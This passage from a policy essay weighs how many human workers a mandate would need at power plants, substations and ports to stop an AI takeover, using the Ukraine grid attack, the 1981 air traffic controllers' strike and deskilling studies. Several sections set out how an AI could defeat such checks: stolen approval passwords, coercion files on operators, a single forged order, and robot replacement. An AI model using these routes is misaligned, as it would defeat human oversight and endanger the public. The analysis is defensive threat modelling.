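The highest estimate based on it is in the LMI Institute's *Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers*, which counts more than 104 million essential workers, or 71 percent of the American workforce. *Estimated N95 Respirator Needs for Nonhealthcare Essential Workers in the United States*, by Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), counts 85.15 million outside health care in order to estimate how many masks the country would need in a pandemic. Its largest groups are 15.6 million people in sales, 10.4 million in education and libraries, and 10.1 million in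 transportation and material moving. Sales and education alone make up 31 percent of the total, and no data center would shut down if all those workers stayed home.

Other definitions give much lower totals. The Economic Policy Institute's *Essential workers by industry, 2019* counts 55.2 million essential workers. *Who Are Essential Workers?* (Geary, Palacios and Tatum, 2020) counts only people who cannot work remotely and gets 49.8 million. It also mentions other estimates ranging from 31 million to 97 million.

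Much of this spread comes from translating the federal list into statistics. According to the CDC's *About the Essential Worker Code Set*, the list mixes whole industries, particular occupations and supply chains, and uses none of the standard codes for classifying workers. Researchers therefore have to choose the codes themselves. A count by occupation may include every cashier in the country, even those in jewelry stores, while a count by industry includes only the grocery cashiers but adds the power company's accountants. The CDC's coding treats an industry as essential if any part of it qualifies.

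The purpose of a count affects whom it includes. Geary and colleagues took their categories from a proposed bill of rights for essential workers, so they counted people who faced infection at work and might deserve sick leave or better pay. Their 17 groups include 9.1 million food service workers and 391,000 household cleaners. Power plant operators and line workers have no group of their own and are counted only if they work for a government. A count of 50 million essential workers can therefore leave out many of the people who keep the electricity on.

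### What a society needs for three months

A stricter count includes only the workers needed to keep people alive. In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues consider a disease so deadly and contagious that huge numbers of workers stay away from work. Several of them work for ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after disasters. They estimate that the United States has 27 million vital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 14 million to 48 million. They define vital workers as the minimum who keep society functioning and probably cannot work from home.

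The low estimate assumes that restaurants and shops close and food is delivered to people's homes, which leaves 5.7 million workers in food and agriculture. It includes every water worker, half of the energy workers (660,000 people), half of those in communications and IT (1.6 million) and a fifth of those in health care. With smaller groups added, the total is about 14 million. The high estimate includes all agricultural and health care workers and roughly two-fifths of those in industry, services and the military, for a total of about 45 million.

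These fractions are assumptions, and nobody has tested whether half of the energy workforce could keep the power on. The paper also covers only three months, so it leaves out many upstream suppliers. An AI system could manage without those suppliers for three months, but not for the five to seven years in which its GPUs wear out.

The most relevant part of the study is a smaller calculation about a single supply chain. To keep making respirators, the United States would need all 17,000 people who produce protective equipment, 5 to 20 percent of postal and telecommunications workers, and 1 to 10 percent of energy workers. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that this group would need about 270,000 high-grade respirators, while all vital workers would need 33 million, about 120 times as many. The gap in the number of workers would be smaller, because some postal and telecommunications workers could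 manage with simpler masks.

An AI system whose only goal is to keep itself running would also need just one chain, though a much bigger one. Its energy workforce can be roughly estimated by scaling up the figures in the respirator study. The activities in that study used about half a percent of the country's energy, but the estimated share of energy workers needed was two to twenty times that, because a network needs staff even when it carries very little. Suppose the chain that sustains AI used 10 percent of a country's energy. By the same method, it would need between a fifth of the energy workforce and all of it. The Economic Policy Institute counts 1.33 million American energy workers, so that would be about 270,000 to 1.33 million people, or 0.16 to 0.78 percent of the labor force.

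### What AI systems could do without

The same data include many workers whom a data center does not need. Health care, food, finance, emergency services, and government and community services account for 37.6 million of the 55.2 million essential workers, and building and facility services account for another 6.8 million, most of whom presumably look after places other than power plants and data centers. Excluding both groups leaves 10.8 million people in energy, transportation, communications and IT, manufacturing, chemicals and water, or 6.3 percent of the labor force. AI systems already do some of the IT work, and many of the truck drivers and factory workers in this group serve only human customers.

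The mandate can leave out the farmers, nurses and teachers who support line workers. The law has to keep people in the line worker's job, but it makes no difference to the chokepoint whether a person or a machine grows the line worker's food. These supporting workers do count when estimating current dependence, because as long as AI systems depend on line workers, they also depend on the people who support them. This makes Cotra's guess of tens of millions easier to believe.

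All of these counts also cover only American workers, and so leave out others who sustain AI, such as miners in Chile and technicians in Taiwan. A worldwide total could easily be several times larger, but it should be compared with the world's workforce. Thirty million people would be 18 percent of the American labor force and only 0.8 percent of the global one. Cotra and Lee's tens of millions include everyone on whom AI systems depend, wherever they live, so comparing that figure with a single country's workforce makes the demographic objection look far stronger than it is.

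### Counting the field crews

A mandate for crews at every plant, port and depot would mostly cover field workers. The figures below come from different years, and several include office staff, so they give only a rough idea of how many workers it would cover.

| Group in the United States | Workers | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Power-line installers and repairers | 131,070 | recent |
| Railroad employees | 224,100 | 2004 |
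| Natural gas distribution employees | 107,600 | 2005 |
| Oil and gas pipeline employees | 31,890 | 2005 |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers on strike | 45,000 | 2024 |
| **Total without truck drivers** | **539,660** | |
| Truck drivers in all industries | 3,280,000 | 2004 |

The groups listed above the total make up 0.32 percent of today's labor force. That figure leaves out plant mechanics, substation technicians, data center staff and West Coast dockworkers, but it would stay below 1 percent even if they doubled it. Adding truck drivers raises the share to 2.2 percent. Anyone who estimates the size of a broad mandate should therefore say first whether it covers trucks, since that decision affects the total more than all the others in the table.

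Supporters of a broad mandate could leave out most of those drivers without much loss, because the largest workforces are near the consumer. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council described an oil and gas sector with about 32,000 pipeline workers and 871,700 gas station workers. An AI system that needed fuel for its power plants would depend on the pipelines. Railroads also move important goods with relatively few workers. The country had about 36,000 locomotive engineers. More than 60 percent of rail freight by weight was coal, chemicals and petroleum products, and the council thought rail suited these goods better than any other land transport.

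Sites at the same step can't always replace each other. The council describes ports as "not typically interchangeable" because each can handle only certain ships and cargoes efficiently. A grain terminal, for example, cannot easily take over from a container port. The council also calls the operators of container cranes and other specialized cranes nearly irreplaceable, and businesses that support water transportation employed only 2,291 crane and tower operators in 2004. A law aimed at the heavy equipment that data centers import could cover the container and heavy-cargo ports and leave out the grain terminals, at least until someone built new cranes elsewhere.

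The number of workers also depends on whether the crew must always be present. If the law required a crew of four at each site day and night, each site would need 20 workers, and 100,000 sites would need 2 million, or 1.2 percent of the American labor force. To reach 10 million, the law would have to cover 500,000 sites. AI systems do not need food, so the law would not need to cover the food sector, which has about 2 million farms and 160,000 factories and warehouses according to the council's report.

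If the crew works ordinary hours and visits five sites a week, the requirement falls to about one worker per site, or roughly 100,000 workers for 100,000 sites. Line workers already operate somewhat like this, driving out when a line comes down instead of standing guard at each pole. Lee's mine in Chile could have a traveling crew too, if the work could wait a few days. But on days when the crew was elsewhere, none of its members would be there to see whether a robot was doing the job.

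## What the workers must be able to do

Supporters of a small mandate and supporters of a large one first disagree about what the workers must be able to do. If the workers only have to refuse permission, a few operators in control rooms are enough. But if someone has to drive to a substation and work a breaker (the heavy switch that connects or disconnects a power line) by hand, the law would have to require people with that skill within reach of every site.

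### Approving, operating and repairing

The lightest duty is approving an action. For example, an AI system might need a person's approval to restart a power plant. If the person refuses, the AI still has every plant that is already running, so the refusal might not affect it for weeks. Refusals take effect faster when approvals expire. If a plant needs a new approval every day to stay on, a refusal stops it within a day. One approver can serve many sites from an office, so this duty needs the fewest people.

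Operating equipment in real time means sitting at the controls while the plant runs. Operators can immediately deprive the AI of the plant's output by shutting the plant down, but if they only walk out, the output may continue, because a power system doesn't need constant commands. An analyst at SANS, an organization that trains cybersecurity staff, had seen many grid control systems fail without any outage, and said the power keeps flowing until something changes the state of the system. Real-time operation needs someone on shift in every control room at all times, which takes about five employees per post. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) leaves some tasks, such as balancing loads within milliseconds, to full automation because humans are too slow.

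If workers refuse to repair equipment, the AI loses each machine only when it breaks. That could take years, although a storm can bring down a power line overnight. Repair also needs the most people, since the equipment is spread over many places. The same crews can act much faster by opening a breaker by hand and locking it, and an AI without robots then needs a crew to close it again.

### How Ukrainian crews restored power by hand

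On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off the electricity of about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by breaking into the computers of three distribution companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, a center through which North American electricity companies share information about threats, traces the break-in to more than six months before the outage. The attackers emailed infected Word and Excel files to office staff, stole passwords, and used them to enter the network that controlled the grid. Logging in remotely apparently required no second proof of identity. Each company used a different control system, and the attackers learned to operate all of them.

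That afternoon the attackers took over the operators' workstations and opened the breakers with the companies' own software. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes operators watching cursors move across their screens as substations shut down. The attackers had changed the passwords, so the operators could not log back in.

The attackers also tried to keep the power off. They wiped computers, cut the backup power to a control center and flooded a company's call center with thousands of calls. Most importantly, they overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations. After that, an operator who recovered a workstation still could not close a breaker from it.

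Estimates of the damage differ. SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 substations and thought the true number was higher. The *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from the CyOTE program at Idaho National Laboratory, gives a figure of more than 50. This is more believable, because one of the three companies alone reported 30.

Field crews restored power by going to the substations, switching the equipment from automatic to manual and closing the breakers themselves. According to SANS, all service returned within three to six hours. At the company that reported 30 substations, every customer had power again by 6:56 p.m., less than three and a half hours after the attack began. Sobczak and Behr found that the worst-hit companies then ran their grids in manual mode for months because they could not trust their networks.

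This is a serious problem for a mandate that covers only control rooms. The operators had all the authority such a mandate would give them, but they lost it within minutes because they exercised it through computers, while the crews kept theirs. An AI system capable of attempting a takeover would presumably be at least as good as these attackers at breaking into a control network.

The Ukrainian crews were turning the power on, while people stopping a takeover would want to turn it off and keep it off, so the case only partly matches the one a mandate is for. The same physical access would let them do this, since a person at a breaker in manual mode can hold it open whatever commands the control room sends. But they would have to do this on every line that feeds the data centers.

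The attack was also small. SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on Ukraine's power system as low. If attackers had opened breakers at thousands of substations, the crews would have needed far longer or far more people.

### Keeping manual controls in the American grid

When the Ukrainian crews arrived, they could use manual controls that their substations still had from the Soviet era, as Behr and Sobczak (2016) reported in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*. In December 2019 the United States passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, part of that year's defense authorization act, to study whether its own grid should have such backups. The act set up a two-year pilot program in the National Laboratories, the Department of Energy's research centers. Researchers were to work with volunteer energy companies to look for new kinds of vulnerability and evaluate ways of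 isolating the most critical control systems. The text of the act, which CustomsMobile reproduces, lists analog and nondigital controls among the technologies to evaluate. An analog control works without software, so an intruder can't log in to it over the network.

Senator King's office, which promoted the bill, said that Ukraine's experience had partly inspired it and that the blackout could have been worse if the country had not relied on manual technology. IEEE Spectrum's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* traces the idea behind the bill to research that Michael Assante started at Idaho National Laboratory. Assante was also one of the three SANS analysts who studied the Ukrainian attack.

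The law called for research and a national engineering strategy, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Its pilot program did not require power companies to keep manual controls or people who could use them. The industry has since started its own work. Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes American power companies' plans to run the grid without its digital layer, partly by preserving hardware such as the pistol-grip handles used to operate switches by hand.

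Keeping manual controls is easier than keeping workers who can use them. E&E News reported that Tom Fanning, then chief executive of the power company Southern, told a conference that the industry could run manually because "We used to do it." In the same article, Marty Edwards of the Department of Homeland Security cautioned that manual control is easier to maintain where a company has the people for it. BRINK News' *Utilities Cybersecurity* makes this point about Ukraine, which "still had the knowledge and manpower to revert", and adds that companies with a longer history of automation would cope less well. A power company that had replaced its field crews with robots would have no workers who had ever used its manual controls.

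### Whether approval alone can stop an AI

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a human "on the loop", who watches an automatic system and can interrupt it, from a human "in the loop", whose approval is part of the decision. A human on the loop is useless as a chokepoint, because the system goes ahead by default if that person is asleep, deceived or locked out. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend having a human in the loop when restoring service after a failure, which is also when an AI system recovering from a shutdown would most need permission.

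But in most control rooms, only software makes the system wait. The Ukrainian control networks accepted commands from anyone who entered a valid username and password. An AI system that stole an approver's password could approve its own requests, and the approver might not find out until later. The European Union's AI Act calls for measures against this in high-risk systems, including, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override. However, Sharma and Pursiainen note that the act still allows fully automated operation.

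A physical limit would be much harder to bypass. Suppose a power plant stays connected only if a person turns a switch in a locked room once a day, and the switch is wired directly to the breaker and has no network connection. An AI couldn't turn it with a stolen password. It would have to coerce or deceive the person, or get a robot into the room.

This makes approval a real barrier, but it removes the main way to reduce staffing. Nobody can turn the switch from an office in another city, so the law requires people at every site. If someone must always be present, approval that an AI cannot forge needs about as many workers as real-time operation. It needs fewer only if workers can visit once a day and leave.

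### People who supervise reliable machines

A genuine approval can still be worthless if the person giving it doesn't understand the request or has stopped paying attention. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), who studied people running industrial plants, gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation*. She observes that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate, including emergencies, which are the hardest part of the job.

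Operators' skills fade when they stop controlling the process by hand. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become inexperienced again, and has to take over just when something is wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

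Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator suddenly called in by an alarm has to make decisions without that preparation.

Workers would also have difficulty staying attentive. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concludes that people cannot do the basic job of monitoring for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. She then asks who will notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

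Even an alert operator may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. A computer can weigh more factors than a person and do it faster, so the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge writes that the monitor has "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough. The problem is worse with an AI system that plans better than the person approving its decisions and acts to get that approval.

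These problems are less damaging to a chokepoint than to ordinary plant safety in one way, because workers resisting a takeover mostly have to stop the process, while the operators Bainbridge described usually had to keep it going. Stopping a plant takes far less skill than stabilizing it. Knowing when to stop it is difficult, because takeover attempts are extremely rare and the AI may control what the operators see on their screens. Workers could do better by acting on an order or an agreed signal from outside the plant than by trying to spot the takeover themselves.

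Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them regular practice on simulators. She adds that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A mandate would have to include funding for that training for as long as the mandate lasted.

### Recent evidence on lost skills

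Researchers have started to measure whether people lose skills when they work with AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (95 percent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). HMP Global Learning Network reported that the association remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

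The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, and something else, such as the mix of patients, could have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution about blaming AI alone.

A newer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without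 it. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant difference between the first and last periods in either group.

The Norwegian study has the advantage of following the same doctors for longer, although some of the inexperienced doctors did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase. Together the two studies leave it uncertain whether using AI for a few months harms an existing skill. They also test only mild disuse, since the doctors kept doing colonoscopies by hand throughout and the AI only pointed things out. A person who monitors an automated power plant may go years without doing the work at all.

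The evidence is stronger that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done for the AI company Anthropic, reports a randomized trial with 52 programmers, most of them junior. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. All then took a quiz without AI.

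Anthropic reported that the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who handed over all the work averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent. These groups were tiny and their members chose their own methods, so the methods may not explain the scores. The quiz also came right after the task, so it did not measure how much anyone would remember a month later.

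Other experiments had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles improved less when AI replaced their own reasoning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI raised people's performance but left their later unaided ability unchanged or lower, with large differences depending on how they used it. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

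For a mandate, the results on learning matter more than those on forgetting. The first workers under the law would have run plants and repaired lines before the robots came, but their replacements would lack that experience. In Noahpinion, Smith similarly worries that in ten years too few programmers may be left to fix the software in farm machinery if it fails. He takes some comfort in the possibility that people could use a different AI to fix it, but that is little help to a crew meant to manage without AI.

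### Making the approver show understanding

In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman suggests building AI systems that must get a person's approval before taking any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. So that approval doesn't become a formality, the person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks. The AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

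Schulman was addressing a different danger, that AI systems which do what people intend would gradually take over decisions because they are faster and cheaper. In his version the AI system itself enforces the rule, which would not protect against a system attempting a takeover. The AI would also write the lesson and the quiz, so it could leave out whatever might lead to a refusal. A chokepoint would need someone other than the AI to set the questions and a physical switch to enforce the answer.

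He concedes that the rule would slow things down and that there would be strong pressure to drop it, but he doesn't estimate the delay. The trial of programmers gives a rough scale. It allowed 35 minutes for working with unfamiliar material and 25 minutes for the quiz, or an hour in all. If each approval took an hour, and requests arrived evenly through the day, the number of approvers would be

**Workers = approvals per day × hours per approval ÷ 24 × coverage factor**

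If each approval took an hour, a country with 1,000 power plants, each needing ten approvals a day, would need 10,000 × 1 ÷ 24 × 5, or about 2,100 approvers. If AI systems across the whole economy needed a million approvals a day, the country would need about 208,000 approvers. A trained operator might handle a familiar request in only five minutes, which would cut both numbers to a twelfth.

The delay from waiting for approval could do more harm than the need for extra staff. The Ukrainian crews restored power in three to six hours. If restoring a grid took 20 consecutive switching steps, and each needed an hour of study before approval, approval alone would take 20 hours. Operators could avoid most of this delay by studying and approving a restoration plan in advance, provided nobody could change the plan afterwards.

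Schulman considers overreach the most serious flaw in his idea. He expects that once regulators are involved, every occupation will press for rules that keep AI out of its jobs, and he cites New York's subway conductors, whose union lobbied to keep them on the trains. A mandate against AI takeover would face the same pressure, and each added occupation would increase the number of workers required without necessarily adding a chokepoint.

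### What each duty means for the headcount

If workers could approve requests remotely, a few thousand people could cover the country's power plants, but an AI that broke into the network could approve its own requests. Approving requests in person would require the 10,000 workers of the small mandate. Having them study each request for an hour would not require more workers unless a plant needed more than 24 approvals a day.

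If only hands-on ability counts, the number of workers depends on which tasks they must do by hand. Opening and closing breakers takes few people. Suppose the country has 5,000 substations and a crew of two can look after five of them. That requires 1,000 crews, or 2,000 people, on duty at any time. Covering every shift would take 10,000 workers, which is no more than the control rooms need.

The number of workers would be large if a law reserved repairs for people, because it would have to keep as many of the country's 131,000 power-line workers as the work required, along with substation technicians and plant mechanics. A law could instead let robots do the repairs and keep the small switching crews in practice with drills. If drills took one day in five, the crews would need a quarter more people to cover the same shifts, or 12,500 instead of 10,000. It is doubtful that drills can replace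 real work, since, as Bainbridge points out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

The skills needed also depend on how long a standoff might last. Switching crews could cut off a data center in an afternoon, but they would need repair workers to keep homes and hospitals supplied with power for months.

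## Whether a small workforce could be coerced, deceived or replaced

A mandate that needs few workers costs little to staff, but having so few workers may also make it easy to defeat. This is why Cotra worries about coerced people and willing defectors. An AI system could keep a file on each of 10,000 operators, listing their debts, their children's schools and their opinion of the government.

The history of coups gives some support to this worry. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people trying to seize a country have needed many others to cooperate, and that this need has held them back. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. AI systems that did those jobs would remove this check. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a similar argument about ordinary government. States have always needed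 their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over their rulers. Rulers who rely on oil revenue can often ignore their people already.

Humans could also plot a takeover, so workers at a chokepoint would have to be willing to refuse orders from their own government as well as from an AI system. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that human plotters would have to trust AI systems to do the work, because they could not easily use people to keep those systems under control. That would make it easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

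### How the chance of consent depends on the rule

Suppose an AI system needs the consent of all 20 people at 20 posts, and each of them refuses with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all of them consent is

**0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12**

or 12 percent. With a second person at each post, 40 people have to consent, and the chance falls to 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent. Twenty more workers have cut the AI's chance to an eighth.

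A far larger workforce can offer much less protection than the 40, any one of whom can stop the AI by refusing. If the AI needs any 1,000 willing workers out of 100,000, and 10 percent are willing, it has 10,000 to choose from and gets the workers it needs even though the other 90 percent refuse.

The same arithmetic applies to the small mandate of 10,000 workers, with ten at each of 1,000 power plants. Suppose 10 percent would work for the AI. If those 1,000 people can work anywhere, they can fully staff 100 plants. If the controls at each plant accept only its own crew, the chance that all ten workers at a given plant are willing is one in ten billion. But if the controls only require two people to turn a switch together once a day, the AI needs two willing workers at a plant, and about 26 percent of the plants would have at least two. The other workers there would have to stop their colleagues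 by force or by calling for help.

More workers can even help the AI. If it needs approval only once, for example to restart a plant, it can wait for a shift that will agree. If 10 percent of workers are willing and each crew has two people, the chance that both members of a given crew would approve is 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of five crews would approve is nearly 5 percent. A worker who refuses at first may also agree later, after a threat to his family.

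### What one lie could do

All these calculations assume that workers decide independently. In practice they hear the same news, take orders from the same people and talk to each other. A single deception can therefore win over all of them at once.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the AI finds a story that everyone believes, such as a forged government order saying that hospitals will lose power unless every plant restarts. If the story fails, each worker refuses with a probability of 10 percent, as before. The chance that all *n* workers consent is then

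**0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ**

The risk is about 17 percent for 20 people, 6.4 percent for 40 and 5 percent for 10,000, so going from 40 workers to 10,000 hardly reduces it. Giving the crews separate sources of information would reduce it more and would require very few extra staff.

American air traffic controllers may have been misled about how the government would respond when about 13,000 of them went on strike in August 1981. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, reports the account of Ben Cleveland, who helped found the controllers' union, PATCO, and later went into management. Cleveland said that just before the strike, a regional vice-president of the union assured him it was an inside deal, in which a short strike would give President Reagan an excuse to give in. The president of the airline pilots' union also recalled PATCO's leader saying that he had a commitment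 from Reagan.

If the members believed this, one false story contributed to more than 11,000 people losing their jobs. There were probably other causes. Cleveland was on the other side by then, and controllers had long complained about stress, old equipment and harsh managers. By March, 78 percent of the union's members were willing to support a strike.

The strike is also evidence of how workers respond to threats. It was illegal, and the strikers risked a fine or a year in prison. Reagan gave them 48 hours to return or lose their jobs. Butterworth and colleagues count only 1,650 who went back, about one in eight. Some of the others thought he was bluffing, so the figure may understate how well a threat works when people believe it. Pressure from colleagues could be strong too. One striker told his supervisors that he had joined because of threats to himself and his family, though he wanted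 his job back and so had an obvious reason to say this.

### How the government replaced the controllers

About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's special investigation, *Air Traffic Control System*. The union expected air travel to stop, but Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reports that 65 percent of airline flights operated as scheduled on Monday, the first day of the strike, and 83 percent on Thursday.

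Their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), put about 2,000 non-striking controllers, 3,000 supervisors and 900 military controllers to work. That was about a third as many people as before. *Technology as strikebreaker* (Hamlin, 1985) describes where some of them came from. In the months before the strike, the FAA had recertified just over 1,000 managers who were former controllers. It closed 70 of the less busy towers, moved their staff elsewhere and brought back 54 retired controllers. Everyone worked a 60-hour week through August. Time spent directing traffic rose from about four hours a day to at least six.

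The FAA also made the work easier. Airlines preferred morning and evening flights, so the FAA had always staffed its centers for those peaks. Now it spread flights evenly through the day, and one controller could handle airspace that two or more had shared. It restricted small aircraft as well, and private and other noncommercial flying within the system fell by a quarter in the next fiscal year. An AI system short of willing operators could shut down its less important data centers and run the rest at a steady load.

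This was hard to keep up. FAA's *World* (1982), a staff magazine, reports that traffic at 22 major airports had risen to as much as 84 percent of its old level by mid-September. The FAA then ordered a 5 percent cut starting in December, partly to give controllers more time off. It was also expensive, with airlines reportedly losing nearly $30 million a day, according to Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*.

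Full replacement took years. More than 45,000 people applied to the FAA's training school within four weeks, and the agency planned to replace the strikers by January 1984. It did lift the last of its special traffic restrictions in December 1983. But McLure (1986), in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities*, gave a House subcommittee these figures for controllers qualified to work every position in their area:

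| Date | Fully qualified controllers |
|---|---|
| July 1981, before the strike | 13,200 |
| After the strike | about 3,400 |
| September 1985 | about 8,300 |

Before the strike, a controller took four to five years to qualify fully. The government changed its promotion rules and roughly halved that time, but only 58 percent of new recruits passed the academy. At the New York Center, one of the worst-hit facilities, managers estimated that 59 percent of the academy's graduates then failed or withdrew. If recruits bound for New York passed the academy at the national rate, about 24 of every 100 would have qualified. In four years the center replaced 57 of the 243 fully qualified controllers it had lost.

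The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) that the FAA had the 15,000 controllers that Congress required. There were still fewer controllers than before the strike, and they handled considerably more traffic. Ten years after the strike, GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found the agency about 700 short of its goal of 18,300.

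The system's safety in the meantime is less clear. NTSB investigators concluded in 1981 that the FAA had kept planes flying without compromising any basic procedure. But the Flight Safety Foundation, cited in GAO's *Problems Facing the Air Traffic Control Work Force*, judged that the system of 1985, though not unsafe, was less safe than before the strike.

For a chokepoint, how well workers can be replaced in the first week matters more than how long it takes to replace them fully. The FAA took ten years to fully replace the striking controllers, but within days it had enough substitutes to keep most flights going. Similarly, three-quarters of a country's electricity would be far more than enough for an AI system trying to survive.

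The striking air traffic controllers lost their power to stop the system because a third of their colleagues kept working and thousands of other people knew the job. Any sensible mandate would also include supervisors and retired operators who cover for sickness, and they could replace a crew that refuses to work. This would be a danger mainly if a government ordered them to do it. Reagan had the law on his side, but an AI acting alone would have to persuade each substitute to work for it.

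AI could also shorten the training that slowed the FAA down. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI systems will direct human manual workers before robots can replace those workers, as in Cotra's example of people with cameras and earpieces. The essay estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, a rough figure based on several guesses about how far ordinary workers and firms could improve. If AI can guide a recruit through a technician's job on the first day, a chokepoint that relies on rare skills could fail before useful robots exist, though one that relies on a key only the crew holds would still work.

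### How many robots it would take

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. The robots could do little useful work, so most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

The parts in shortest supply are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. When the report was written, reducer output could support at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become good at most manual jobs, production could clearly reach 1.5 million to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 million to 10 million.

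A robot can work day and night without leave, so replacing a mandate's workers could take only as many robots as there are people on duty at one time. With a coverage factor of five, that is a fifth of the headcount. The table shows how long it would take to produce that many robots if every humanoid made went to these posts and none broke down.

| Mandate | People on duty | At 16,000 robots a year | At 500,000 a year | At 3 million a year |
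|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 workers, 1,000 sites | 2,000 | 6.5 weeks | 1.5 days | 6 hours |
| 2 million workers, 100,000 sites | 400,000 | 25 years | 10 months | 7 weeks |
| 10 million workers, 500,000 sites | 2 million | 125 years | 4 years | 8 months |

These times are too short, because robots need charging and repair. Lee says the typical prototype runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. If each post needed three robots, the times would triple.

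Even so, limits on robot production would not protect the smallest workforce. Once robots can do the work, the AI would need to obtain only a few thousand, and the mandate would depend entirely on keeping those robots out of the plants. Replacing a workforce of millions would take longer because of the production limits, which is one of the better arguments for a large mandate.

The robot factories would also need people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take the equivalent of about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. But these estimates assume that people manage the whole expansion, and they don't account for robots helping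 to build more robots.

### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder considers what would happen if robots built more robots. He starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He argues that such a system could do physical work too, because people have used remote-controlled machines to do skilled jobs for decades. A robot that cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

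To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Building many more factories is little use today because there would be nobody to staff them. If factories could also make the workers, a country could put most of its output into making more of both. Binder finds that output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

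Growth would start more slowly because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few machine tools for making them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Forethought also estimates that the number of robots would initially double in about a year, based partly on comparing what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. Both estimates assume that AI can already do all the thinking, so they do not show when this growth would begin.

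Steady doubling makes a large workforce much less useful as a source of delay:

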